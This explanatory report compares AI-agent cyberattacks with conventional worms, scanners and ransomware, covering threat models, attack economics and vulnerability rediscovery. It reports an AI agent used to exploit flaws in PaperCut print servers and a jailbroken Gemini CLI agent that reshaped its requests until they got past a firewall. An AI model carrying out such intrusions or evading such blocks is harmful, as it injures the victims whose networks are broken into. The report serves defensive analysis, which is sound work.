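# AI-Enabled Cyberattacks Compared with Conventional Automated Intrusion: Threat Models and Evidence

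## How automated intrusion works and what AI adds to it

Automated intrusion means breaking into computers with software that follows fixed rules, with no person directing each attempt. Criminals and spies have done it for decades. Their programs search the internet for machines with a known weakness, try to exploit it on each one and, where they succeed, leave something behind that earns money or gives access later. A computer with a public internet address receives a steady stream of such attempts, whoever owns it.

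Attackers have recently begun to use AI agents, which are language models connected to software tools, for parts of this work and sometimes for nearly all of it. It is hard to say how much harm the agents add, because the older programs already do a great deal of harm without them.

### The steps of an intrusion

Defenders often describe an attack using the Cyber Kill Chain, a model with seven stages in the version listed in *Enabling Cyber Security Education through Digital Twins and Generative AI* (2025). Five steps are enough to compare AI with older automation: finding reachable machines, identifying their software, getting in, working inside the network, and achieving the attacker's goal.

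Finding machines is the easiest step to automate. A scanner sends a short message to every address on the internet and records which ones reply. Microsoft's *Human-operated ransomware attacks* (2020) described a ransomware group whose scanning tool could cover the whole internet in under six minutes. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key. Scanners do not distinguish real targets from fake ones, so researchers set up honeypots, decoy computers that record whatever attackers send them.

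Scripts also identify software well. Many programs send their name and version number in their first reply, and a script only has to look these up in a list of versions with known flaws.

Attackers then get in through either a password or a flaw. A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in software that lets someone do something the owner did not allow, and an exploit is the code or input that makes use of it. Attackers use scripts to guess passwords. The group that Microsoft followed, for example, ran tools that tried common account names one after another. Attackers also use scripts to run an exploit against thousands of machines, but a skilled person first had to find the flaw and write the exploit that everyone else copied.

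The first machine an attacker breaks into is usually of little value. Post-entry work is everything the attacker does next, such as exploring the network, stealing passwords, moving to other machines and copying data. In an organisation that runs on Windows, the goal is domain administrator control, which means full control of the accounts and computers in its network. Post-entry work long needed people because every network is different. The operators of Doppelpaymer, a ransomware program that could not spread by itself, moved through each victim's network manually. Microsoft found that they stole one set of passwords after another until they held an administrator's account. Some post-entry work is automated. Worms, which are self-spreading programs, move between machines without human control, and human intruders use ready-made scripts for routine tasks. But a worm uses the same techniques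 on every network and stops where they fail.

Attackers can automate some ways of profiting from an intrusion. A script can set a hijacked machine to mine cryptocurrency or add it to a botnet, a network of such machines under one controller. Setting a ransom took human judgement, and the group in Microsoft's account adjusted its price to what it knew about the victim.

Human involvement also affects the damage. Microsoft's *What is ransomware?* advises that automated ransomware usually requires only the removal of the malicious software, while after a human-operated attack the victim has to remove the intruder from the whole network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI can now support attackers at several steps of an attack. It can add the most at steps that scripts did not cover, such as writing exploits and working inside a network after entry.

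### The life of a flaw

Suppose a small hotel runs its own web server, with a booking program from an outside software company. The program has a flaw, unnoticed for two years, that lets a visitor run commands of their choosing on the server by filling in one form in an unusual way.

An honest researcher who finds a software flaw would report it privately to the company that makes the software, but a criminal might start exploiting it at once. A flaw that is attacked before the company has released a fix is called a zero-day, because the company has had zero days to repair it. Some writers use the term more loosely for any flaw unknown to the software's maker. Few flaws are known to have been exploited this way. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) at Google's threat intelligence group counted 90 zero-days exploited in real attacks in 2025. The group's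 yearly count stayed between 60 and 100 over the previous four years.

The software company now releases a fix, or patch, and the flaw gets an entry, called a CVE, in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. From this point the flaw is an n-day, meaning that it is publicly known or already fixed but can still be exploited on machines without the update. The time between the release of the patch and its installation on the hotel's server is the hotel's patch window.

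A published fix protects those who install it, but it also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to work out where the flaw was. Once someone posts an exploit, others can add it to their scanning programs. The result is mass exploitation, in which attackers use one flaw against every vulnerable machine they can reach without choosing victims individually. If an intruder gets in before the patch is installed, the patch closes the flaw but doesn't remove the intruder. Some forgotten servers run for years without an update, and scripts keep finding them until someone shuts them down.

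A case from 2026 followed much the same course at higher speed. It involved PaperCut, a program that schools and companies use to manage their printers. Help Net Security's *Attackers plant remote access tools on compromised PaperCut servers* reported that attackers had used two unknown flaws in the program before its maker's first warning on August 27. SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents* dates the emergency fixes to the same day. The flaws were zero-days until those fixes came out and n-days afterwards. GreyNoise, a security company that runs a worldwide network of decoy sensors, describes what happened next in *AI orchestrated campaign against PaperCut NG/MF*. On August 31 an attacker had AI agents download the flawed and repaired versions, compare them and build an exploit. The agents ran code on a victim's server just under four hours after starting.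 Mass exploitation began the next morning and reached at least 440 installations at 395 identified organisations.

### Scripts and agents

A language model by itself takes in text, produces text and stops. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) notes that it has no memory between calls and cannot run a tool, only express a request to run one. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and a control loop. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) counts among its functions the keeping of state, so that a long job can resume where it left off. Model and harness together make an AI agent, and it works in a cycle:

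1. The harness sends the model a goal, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model's output names a tool and what to do with it.
3. The harness runs the tool and adds the result, including any error message, to the record.
4. The cycle repeats until the goal is met or the harness ends the run.

The harness and the model can come from different companies. In the PaperCut campaign, the harness was OpenAI's Codex and the model came from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

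Suppose the hotel's web designer has moved the booking form to an unusual address. A script requests the usual address, receives a "not found" reply, logs a failure and goes on to the next hotel. An agent adds the reply to the record, and the model's next output may well be a request for the home page, which links to the form. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between tools that exploit known flaws by following pre-programmed rules and agents that adapt to unfamiliar systems.

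Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026) describes a small example. A criminal who controlled eight computers in a dental clinic had Google's Gemini agent move the controlling server to a new machine. The new server returned an error, which the agent diagnosed and fixed. A firewall then blocked the agent's requests, so the agent changed their format until they got through. The move took six minutes, and the criminal did none of the debugging.

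Agents can persist in this way for much longer. The Business Times' *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100* describes a hacker who gave agents instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters. At one large company, the agents found no weakness in the main public application, so they searched digital records for related systems. They found a control panel and, after hours of trial and error, reported a way in. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) still described its own hacking framework as only "semi-autonomous", because complex cases needed a person's strategic insight.

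The difference between agents and scripts is easy to exaggerate. A good script has branches for many situations, and when it fails in a new one, its author can study the failure and release a better version. An agent has the advantage of making such repairs during the attack. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, an analysis of files that the PaperCut attacker had left exposed, found a record of failure analysis, code changes and repeated waves of retries. Agents also write scripts, so a fast, repetitive attack may still have an agent behind it. One of the first things the PaperCut agents produced was a tool that could attack many targets at once.

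Not every agent adapts well. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested several agents on a university network of about 8,000 machines, with the university's permission. Incalmo, an agent with a rigid task plan, stalled while surveying the network and found nothing. GPT-5's results varied with the harness it ran in. With the researchers' own harness, it scored higher than five of ten human professionals. With Codex it scored higher than two, and with CyAgent it scored below all ten. A test therefore measures the model and harness together, and a poor score may be due only to a poor harness.

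### Harm with and without AI

Suppose 1,000 hotels run the flawed booking program and ordinary scripts would break into 900 of them within a month. An attacker with AI agents gets to 600 of those 900 first and also breaks into 50 that the scripts would have missed. A count of "AI attacks" would be 650, although only 50 of those hotels are additional victims. The other 600 are also worse off if the agents copy every guest's passport details and the scripts would only have mined cryptocurrency, but showing this requires knowing what the scripts would have done.

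Risk researchers distinguish the baseline, which is the harm that would occur without AI, from the marginal risk, which is the difference AI makes. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) applies this distinction to the misuse of openly released models, and *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) applies it to each step of a cyberattack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) first estimates the baseline, assuming attackers make no significant use of AI, and then estimates what full use of AI would add.

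The best-known count without a baseline came from *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper by researchers at MIT and the company Safe Security. It attributed 2,272 of 2,811 ransomware events in 2023 and 2024, or about 81%, to groups that used AI, and its summary restated this as the claim that AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". But the figure includes every recorded attack by those groups, whether or not the attack involved AI. The paper even gave WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms from 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks. MIT's business school withdrew the paper after experts objected, as TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reported.

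The same gap can remain even when the evidence is much better. AI agents clearly broke into those 440 PaperCut installations. But the SANS Internet Storm Center's *SANS Stormcast Tuesday, September 1st, 2026* (2026) announced a publicly available PaperCut exploit on the day the mass exploitation began, so attackers without AI could soon have entered many of the same servers. What the agents did after breaking in was more distinctive. GreyNoise saw them gain domain administrator control at 12 organisations, in as little as five minutes. They may have been able to do this at more organisations, since the attacker did not promptly follow up on every victim.

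### Three different comparisons

Studies of AI and hacking compare AI with scripts or skilled people, or compare people using AI with the same people working unaided. Results can differ widely depending on the comparison, even for the same tasks.

Comparing AI with scripts shows what AI changes for the ordinary victim of mass exploitation. A fair test would run conventional tools and an AI agent against the same machines. Lin and colleagues did not do that, but they found that the weaker AI agents mostly reported the sort of flaw that an ordinary scanner finds. On the network tested, those agents added little to older automation.

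Comparing AI with skilled people shows whether it can replace scarce labour. In the same study, the researchers' best agent placed second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, although about a fifth of its reports were wrong. One version of the agent cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. This is a concern for defenders who had relied on such work being expensive, but it does not show how many more break-ins will follow.

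The remaining comparison, between people with AI and people without it, measures uplift, the increase in an attacker's success, volume or damage due to AI. People who have already attempted a task may do better the second time, so the usual method is to randomly assign some people to use AI and others to work without it. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind with 157 participants, run between September 2025 and January 2026. On the easiest attack sequence, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical users, but the estimates were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder sequences, with or without AI. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (IT Brief New Zealand, 2026) describes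 a much larger hacking contest, with 120 AI-assisted teams and 958 human-only teams. These teams were not randomly assigned, so any gap in their results may partly reflect other differences between the teams that used AI and those that didn't.

The trial found only a small uplift from AI, but its participants used a chatbot and carried out the steps themselves. A few weeks later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported results for the same challenges using an AI agent, Claude Code, with newer models and prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge. The agent solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Because an agent carries out most of the steps itself, the small uplift from a chatbot is not an upper limit on what a novice can do with an agent.

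Sperisen and colleagues point out that unskilled attackers could already exploit known flaws if a better programmer had prepared the code. Where such code is public, a novice with an agent and a novice with a downloaded exploit may well get into the same server. The difference between them would then lie mostly in what they do once inside.

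## Six threat models and what each predicts

A threat model describes who attacks what, how, at what cost and with what result. Defenders need one because they cannot guard against every possible attack. Six threat models cover most claims about AI and hacking. They differ on which part of an attack AI makes cheaper and how much harm follows, so this section starts with what an attack costs and earns.

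### When an attack pays

Criminals who attack for money need their attacks to pay on average. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, *V* the money that a success brings in and *c* the cost of an attempt. The attack pays when

*p* × *V* > *c*

Herley (2016) uses the same condition in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*. The average must include failed attempts, and the cost must include finding suitable victims and turning access into money.

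Suppose a gang breaks into small companies. It succeeds in one attempt out of ten and makes $10,000 from each success, so an attempt brings in $1,000 on average. If the gang pays a skilled person $2,000 to carry out each attempt, it loses an average of $1,000 per attempt. If an AI agent does the same work for $100, the gang gains an average of $900 per attempt. The companies' defences are the same in both cases, but in the first case the companies were safe because attacking them was unprofitable.

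A lower cost also lets the gang fail more often without losing money. The gang breaks even when *p* equals *c* divided by *V*, which is 20% for the person and 1% for the agent. An agent with a fifth of the person's success rate would still make $100 per attempt on average.

Before AI agents, attackers could keep costs this low only by treating every victim alike. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) distinguishes scalable attacks, whose cost hardly grows with the number of people attacked, from non-scalable ones, which take effort for each person. One spam campaign sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If that only covered its costs, the same money would pay for an hour of minimum-wage work on each of 386 people. To break even, an attacker who spends an hour on each person must therefore earn about 900,000 times as much per person. Personal attention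 doesn't raise the success rate nearly enough to make up the difference. In an experiment Herley cites, personalised phishing emails fooled 4.5 times as many recipients as generic ones (72% against 16%).

The manual attacker has to pick rich victims instead, and there are few of them. Herley notes that fewer than 2% of people in the United States have above-average wealth, because a small number of fortunes pull the average up. So most people never face an attacker who spends time on them personally.

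Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) explains why very careless people often escape. Suppose someone protects a bank account holding $100 with their dog's name. An attacker doesn't know which customers have such a password. Florêncio and Herley suppose that 1% of customers use their dog's name, and that a program can discover the dog's name for 1% of customers and the bank username for 1%. The attack then works on one customer in a million. If 100 criminals try it, they all get into the same accounts and have to share the money. Each criminal gains an average of a ten-thousandth of a cent per customer attacked, so nobody bothers, and the careless customers are safe because there are too few of them.

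AI makes this selection problem easier but doesn't remove it. Suppose one company in 10,000 would yield the $10,000 and the rest nothing. The gang needs some visible sign to pick out the profitable companies. By the method in Herley's 2016 paper, that sign has to be about 2,000 times as common among the profitable companies as among the others if each attempt costs $2,000, and about 100 times as common if it costs $100. Herley compares this with mammograms, where a positive result is only about 14 times as common among women who have breast cancer as among those who don't, after decades of work on the test.

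The value of a successful attack can also fall. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need go-betweens to pass the money on, and Herley considers the supply of go-betweens a tighter limit than the supply of stolen passwords. If many gangs acquire agents, they will compete for the same victims and oversupply the market for stolen access. In the example, the agent is no longer profitable once a successful attack is worth less than $1,000.

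### The six models

The continuity model predicts that most harm will still come from ordinary automated attacks on known flaws and weak passwords. AI saves a criminal with a working script very little, since one more attempt already takes almost no money or effort. Allodi and Massacci (2015) give a reason to expect continuity. What they call the work-averse attacker keeps using an old exploit as long as it works and leaves most new flaws alone. They tested this idea on attack records from the security company Symantec. More recently, net.wars' *The Sutton effect* reported on a workshop paper by Ben Collier, Jack Hughes and Daniel Thomas, who found that AI-assisted programming had so far made little difference to the cybercrime business.

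Faster use of patched flaws involves much the same criminals. Here AI makes it easier to turn a published fix into an exploit, and *p* rises because fewer machines have the update when the attack arrives. Exploit writing used to take skilled people weeks. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND study by Ablon and Bogart, found a median of 22 days from finding an exploitable flaw to having a working exploit. The PaperCut agents took under four hours, although they had a published fix to study. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an essay from the think tank CSIS, reports that attackers now start scanning within minutes of a CVE announcement and calls rapid patching a necessity.

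Zero-day discovery at scale would let many attackers afford zero-days, which only a few could before. AI lowers the cost of finding a flaw and writing the first exploit. Zhuo and colleagues point out that this cost is the same however many people use the program, so attackers have concentrated on popular software. Suppose only 20 hotels use a booking program, and a skilled team would charge $50,000 to find and exploit a flaw in it. That is $2,500 per hotel, too much if an attempt brings in $1,000 on average. If AI does the job for $1,000, the cost falls to $50 per hotel, and the program's obscurity no longer protects the hotels.

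Hands-on intrusion at scale covers the work attackers do after they enter a network. The typical attacker is a ransomware gang that can get into more networks than its members have time to explore. Agents reduce the labour needed for each victim, and they may also raise *V*. Zhuo and colleagues expect agents to read a victim's documents, images and recordings and choose the most profitable way to exploit that victim. Gangs have relied on generic ransom demands because researching each victim this way cost too much.

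In the threat model of a wider pool of attackers, AI lets people carry out serious intrusions without the years of training they would otherwise need. Sperisen and colleagues hold this view based on their agent tests. CSIS is more doubtful because AI-written code often contains errors that an unskilled person cannot recognise. It expects the largest gains among mid-tier groups, such as the ransomware gang Akira, which have enough skill to check the output but too few people to work at the speed and scale they want.

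The last model is a simultaneous attack on shared systems, in which one actor or a self-spreading agent disables many critical systems at once. AI makes it cheaper to run many different intrusions in parallel. Zhuo and colleagues warn of failures that spread through infrastructure faster than people can respond, as attackers move from poorly maintained components into more sensitive systems. But the attacker in their paper wants profit and has no state backing, and so has little reason to shut down a power grid. This model therefore requires a hostile government, a saboteur or an agent that nobody controls. The profit condition is little help in predicting what any of these would do, because they don't need to make money from their attacks.

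| Threat model | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Old flaws and weak passwords still account for most harm, and total harm stays close to its earlier trend | Harm rises well above the trend through attacks that scripts could not have carried out |
| Faster use of patched flaws | The time from fix to first attack shrinks across many products, and more victims are hit before they can reasonably update | Attack times stay the same, or the early attacks reach only machines that scripts would soon have entered |
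| Zero-day discovery at scale | The yearly number of zero-days used in real attacks climbs far above its recent range of 60 to 100, and ordinary criminals use many of them | Researchers find many more flaws, but attackers do not use more zero-days |
| Hands-on intrusion at scale | Small groups take full control of many networks at once and tailor the theft or ransom to each | Agents get in but then stall, or wait for a person to take over |
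| Wider pool of attackers | People with no earlier record of skill complete serious intrusions from entry to damage | Groups that were already capable carry out nearly all serious AI-assisted intrusions |
| Simultaneous attack on shared systems | One actor disables several critical systems together, or an agent spreads through unlike networks by itself | Agents repeatedly fail to move between unlike networks, and separate systems stay up when one falls |

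Several of these models can be true at once. The PaperCut campaign, for example, fits both faster use of patched flaws and hands-on intrusion at scale. The absence of predicted attacks is weaker evidence against some models than against others. Criminals attack every day, so a year without faster exploitation would be substantial evidence against the model that predicts it. A year without a simultaneous attack is very weak evidence against that model, because such an attack might happen only once in decades.

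### Whether flaws run out

Defenders can try to counter zero-day discovery at scale by using the same AI to find the same flaws and fix them first. Whether this works depends partly on how many flaws there are, a question security researchers were debating long before AI could find any.

Schneier (2014), in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, argues that fixing a flaw leaves attackers noticeably fewer to find only if flaws are sparse. If they are plentiful, attackers and defenders will mostly find different ones, so a fix makes little difference. He thought flaws were plentiful but that some were much easier to find than others, so tools that remove whole classes of easy flaws could still help a great deal. The security expert Dan Geer, quoted in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023), believed flaws were scarce enough that a buyer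 could corner the world market in them. The paper itself concludes that modern software in use always contains more undiscovered flaws.

Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) offers a way to reconcile these views. Intensive research can make flaws scarce in one important program, such as the Chrome browser, but there is an enormous amount of other code, and programmers keep writing more. If this is right, AI could make the most popular programs much safer while attackers turn to less-studied software such as hotel booking systems. A large company can pay to have its software searched for flaws repeatedly, but a program with 20 customers may have no one left to fix it.

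*Is finding security holes a good idea?* (Rescorla, 2004), the first serious attempt to measure depletion, studied how old flaws were when someone found them. If researchers were using up the supply of flaws, discoveries in a given version of a program should have declined over time, but the data showed little sign of this. Even with assumptions that favoured depletion, it took about two and a half years for half of a program's flaws to be found, and the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery.

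Rescorla then asked whether a researcher who finds a flaw should report it at all. The attacks that follow a published fix cause some amount of harm, *C*<sub>pub</sub>. Silence causes no harm unless a criminal finds the same flaw, with probability *p*<sub>r</sub>. In that case there is a period of secret attacks, costing *C*<sub>priv</sub>, and then the public attacks follow anyway. Reporting reduces harm only if

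*p*<sub>r</sub> × (*C*<sub>priv</sub> + *C*<sub>pub</sub>) > *C*<sub>pub</sub>

Suppose the public attacks would cost $10 million and the secret ones $2 million. Reporting a flaw then helps only if the chance that someone else will rediscover it is above 83%. Rescorla thought the chance was far lower for most flaws and found little evidence that disclosure was worthwhile.

*The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) challenged both halves of this argument. Ozment traced the flaws in one version of the OpenBSD operating system to the dates when programmers introduced them, and found signs that the supply of flaws was shrinking. Later work with more data confirmed the decline but found it was slower. Ozment also examined Microsoft's security bulletins for 2002 to 2004. Of 182 flaws that Microsoft credited to outside finders, at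 least 14, or 7.7%, had two or three independent finders. These finders all reported the flaw before the fix came out, usually within a few months, so the share found more than once over a longer period was probably higher.

Ablon and Bogart studied more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016 that their owners had kept private. After a year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws. CyberScoop gives the study's other figures as 0.87% after 90 days and 40% after 14 years. On average, a flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years. Ozment's figure of 7.7% in a few months may be higher than the 0.87% in 90 days because flaws that people report to Microsoft are easier to find than those that professionals keep private.

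The RAND figures are also less exact than they look. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that the collection was small and possibly unusual. It also notes that the study counted flaws that became public, whereas critics of secrecy worry most that other spies will find a flaw and stay silent. The blogger hboeck argues that nobody could calculate the true rediscovery rate without seeing the zero-days everyone else held.

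These numbers come from a time when people did the searching, and AI undermines several of the assumptions behind them. Rescorla treated discovery as random, with different people looking in different places. Ozment listed similar tools among the reasons why two people find the same flaw, and attackers and defenders who run similar AI models have very similar tools. This should raise *p*<sub>r</sub> and make a secret stock of flaws lose its value sooner. AI also allows far more searching. CSIS reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, found thousands of serious zero-days in a wide range of software. People had clearly not come close to finding all the flaws, but it is still unclear whether AI can. A better test would be to search the same programs again with an equally capable model and count the flaws it finds.

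Easier exploit writing weakens the case for reporting, because it makes a published fix more dangerous to everyone who hasn't installed it. If the public attacks in the example cost $20 million instead of $10 million, the chance of rediscovery has to exceed 91% before reporting helps. Faster updating lowers that threshold, so the benefit of AI discovery for defenders depends heavily on how quickly fixes reach machines.

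In simple models that Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe presented in 2019, increasing investment by both sides favours attackers at first and defenders later. To see how this can happen, suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently find a share *x* of them. Attackers can use the flaws they find and defenders miss, which on average number 100 × *x* × (1 − *x*). If each side finds 10% of the flaws, attackers have 9 to use. They have 25 if each side finds 50%, 9 again at 90%, and about one at 99%.

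However, attackers may need only one flaw, and even at 99% they have a 63% chance of holding at least one that defenders missed. The calculation also favours defenders by assuming that every machine receives a fix at once and that updates add no new flaws. But if the two sides use similar models and find mostly the same flaws, attackers will have fewer left over than calculated. Popular, well-maintained software could plausibly reach the point where more searching helps defenders, but unmaintained software cannot, because nobody fixes the flaws that searching finds.

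### Whether autonomous attacks are the wrong worry

CSIS thinks much of this discussion concerns the wrong danger. It accepts that Mythos can find and exploit zero-days by itself, and that 72.4% of its attempts to develop a working exploit succeeded in testing. But Anthropic had given access only to selected companies, and attackers were doing far less than a laboratory could. They mostly used AI to do familiar things faster, such as researching targets and writing phishing messages. The security company CrowdStrike counted 89% more attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" in 2025 than in 2024, but most relied on existing methods. CSIS called autonomous attacks "largely aspirational" and cited a break-in at nine Mexican government agencies, in which one person used AI tools heavily but still directed every stage. On this view, defenders who prepare for AI-discovered zero-days while neglecting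 stolen passwords would be spending their money badly.

The CrowdStrike figure supports CSIS's caution even more than the essay suggests. Like the figure in the withdrawn MIT paper, it counts every attack by groups that use AI.

Zhuo and colleagues' economic argument is the best reply to CSIS, which describes AI as changing the timelines of attacks but not their type. In the example of the gang, the type of attack stayed the same, but its cost fell from $2,000 to $100, so companies that had never been worth attacking became profitable targets. Small businesses such as dental clinics then face methods that criminals have used for years against large companies. Agents don't need to invent anything or succeed often for this to happen, as long as they are cheap enough that the occasional success pays for the failures.

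The PaperCut campaign also weakens the claim about autonomy, because agents did most of the work and the attacker did not need access to Mythos. CSIS had good reason to call such attacks rare when it wrote, but defence budgets also have to cover the next few years.

The economic reply assumes that criminals can turn access to thousands of small victims into money as cheaply as agents can obtain that access. Herley's work gives reason to doubt this, because thieves have often had far more stolen passwords than they could use. Ransomware avoids the problem of reversible bank transfers by having the victim pay, but someone still has to set a price, negotiate and collect. If agents can do that work too, many of the small organisations that attackers used to ignore will become worth attacking; otherwise, gangs may end up with access to many more networks than they can profit from.

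## What worms, botnets and mass exploitation achieved without AI

Long before AI agents existed, automated attacks gave intruders control of more machines than they could profit from. A handful of attacks between 2001 and 2023 showed how fast and widely malicious programs could spread, and how much damage they could do.

### How fast a worm can spread

Every machine that a worm infects searches for more victims, so the number of infections grows exponentially at first and levels off as uninfected machines become scarce. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted this pattern to Code Red, a 2001 worm that attacked Microsoft web servers. Their equation, which also describes epidemics, can be written as

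d*I*/d*t* = *βI*(1 − *I*/*N*)

Here *I* is the number of infected machines at time *t*, and d*I*/d*t* is how fast that number is growing. *N* is the number of vulnerable machines on the internet. *β* is the number of new victims that one infected machine finds per unit of time while almost every vulnerable machine is still uninfected. The term in brackets is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has not yet reached. While that share is close to 1, infections double about every 0.69/*β* units of time (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2).

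The equation assumes that the worm tries addresses at random, that *β* is the same for every machine, and that nobody repairs or disconnects a machine during the outbreak. Under these assumptions *β* equals *s* × *N* / 4.3 billion, where *s* is the number of addresses each copy tries per second and 4.3 billion is the number of possible internet addresses at the time. A worm therefore spreads faster through popular software, and every patched machine slows its spread to the others. Code Red stopped spreading on July 19, 2001 and revived on August 1 with the same code, but *β* had fallen from 1.8 to 0.7 per hour. Staniford and colleagues inferred that administrators had fixed more than half of the vulnerable servers between the two outbreaks.

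Slammer, released on January 25, 2003, attacked Microsoft's SQL Server database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that infections doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute and eventually reached at least 75,000 machines. This gives a *β* of 0.69/8.5, or about 0.08 per second, so each infected machine infected another about every 12 seconds. The paper's figure of 7 per minute is the number of doublings, not *β*. The scanning rate gives a similar *β*, since each copy tried about 4,000 of the 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses per second, and 4,000 × 75,000 / 4.3 billion is 0.07.

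The equation predicts that Slammer, starting from one machine, would infect half of the 75,000 machines in about 2 minutes 18 seconds and 90% in about 2 minutes 45 seconds. The real worm passed 90% within 10 minutes, slower than predicted because its traffic clogged the networks it was using. At 4,000 scans per second each, 75,000 copies would have sent 300 million scans per second, but the total peaked at just over 55 million.

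The number of machines infected by Code Red had taken 37 minutes to double. Code Red had to wait for a reply from each address, whereas Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte message and could send the next one immediately. Writing Slammer did not require exceptional skill. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) judged in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that its programmer was decent but unremarkable, had borrowed much of the code from a published exploit, and had made mistakes in the part that generated random addresses. Microsoft had released a fix six months before the worm appeared.

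Slammer only used infected machines to send more copies of itself. The traffic alone caused cancelled flights, cash machine failures and problems with terminals at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. Many sites began blocking the traffic within an hour, but the worm had already infected nearly every machine it could. Nicholas Weaver, one of the researchers, told the San Diego Supercomputer Center that a slightly larger version could have erased the victims' hard drives.

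### A worm one day after the fix

The Witty worm, which appeared on March 19, 2004, exploited a flaw in firewall products from Internet Security Systems, which had announced the flaw and released a fix only the day before. *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004) reports that this was the shortest gap then known between the announcement of a flaw and a worm that used it. Each copy of the worm sent out 20,000 messages, overwrote a random section of the disk, and repeated the cycle until the machine crashed or someone restarted it.

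Witty reached most of its victims in 45 minutes, even though at most about 12,000 machines were vulnerable, less than a sixth of Slammer's total. Users of less common software had considered themselves fairly safe from worms because a random scan would rarely find them. Witty's victims had also taken more care than most, since they were all running security software. To avoid infection, they would have had to install the update within about a day.

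Witty infected 110 machines in its first ten seconds, far more than random scanning from one machine could explain. Shannon and Moore concluded that the attacker had prepared a list of targets or already controlled a group of machines. *The (wrong) theory* (Errata Security, 2014) instead attributes the early infections to US Defense Department monitoring. The department used the vulnerable products to monitor traffic to perhaps a tenth of all internet addresses, so one of the worm's first random messages would have infected a monitoring machine, and fast links would have carried the worm to others. The two accounts differ on how much preparation the attack took, but in both, somebody either turned a newly announced flaw into a working worm in about a day or knew of the flaw beforehand.

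### Mirai and default passwords

Mirai was a worm-like program that broke into cameras, video recorders and home routers by guessing their default passwords, so it didn't need a software flaw. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, reconstructed its growth from August 2016 to February 2017. An infected device scanned random addresses and tried ten logins on each device that answered, drawn from a list of only 62 username and password pairs. When one worked, the infected device reported it to a server, and a separate program logged in and installed Mirai.

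Mirai infected about 64,500 devices in its first 20 hours. Infections initially doubled every 75 minutes, much more slowly than Slammer's, perhaps because the devices had little computing power and password guessing often failed. The botnet had 200,000 to 300,000 devices for much of the autumn. It peaked at 600,000 in late November, after one version gained an exploit for a flaw in home routers.

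Mirai's operators used these devices to flood chosen targets with traffic. The website of the security journalist Brian Krebs received 623 gigabits per second, 35 times the average of earlier attacks on the site. The French hosting company OVH reported attacks exceeding 1,000 gigabits per second, according to Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*. In October, an attack on Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, disrupted access to Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter. Antonakakis and colleagues think the attacker was probably trying to disrupt gaming services and affected Dyn's other customers by accident.

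Mirai's author published its source code on September 30, 2016, and competing operators soon ran their own versions. Researchers found 33 separate groups of control servers. Publishing a program can therefore let more people carry out attacks without AI, at least when the attacks are as simple as this one. However, Mirai did not survive a restart, and its operators had little interest in the rest of the device owner's network.

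### WannaCry and NotPetya

The two most destructive worms of 2017 used the same flaw in Windows file sharing. Microsoft released a patch for it on March 14. A month later, a group called the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, an exploit the US National Security Agency had developed for the flaw. Other attackers could now reliably break into millions of unpatched computers without having to develop an exploit themselves.

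WannaCry, ransomware that spread by itself and demanded about $300 in bitcoin, struck on May 12, 59 days after the fix. Within two days, Europol, the European Union's police agency, counted more than 200,000 victims in 150 countries. The worm disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, and the British health department later put the cost to the health service at £92 million. Estimates of worldwide losses ranged from hundreds of millions of dollars to the $4 billion suggested by Cyence, a company that models cyber risk. The damage would probably have been worse if the researcher Marcus Hutchins had not registered a web address that the worm checked before running. Once the address responded, new copies shut down.

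The WannaCry attackers collected only about $140,000, or roughly 70 cents per infected computer. The worm infected computers automatically but had no reliable way to match a payment to a victim, so someone had to send out decryption keys by hand. Word soon spread that paying did not bring files back.

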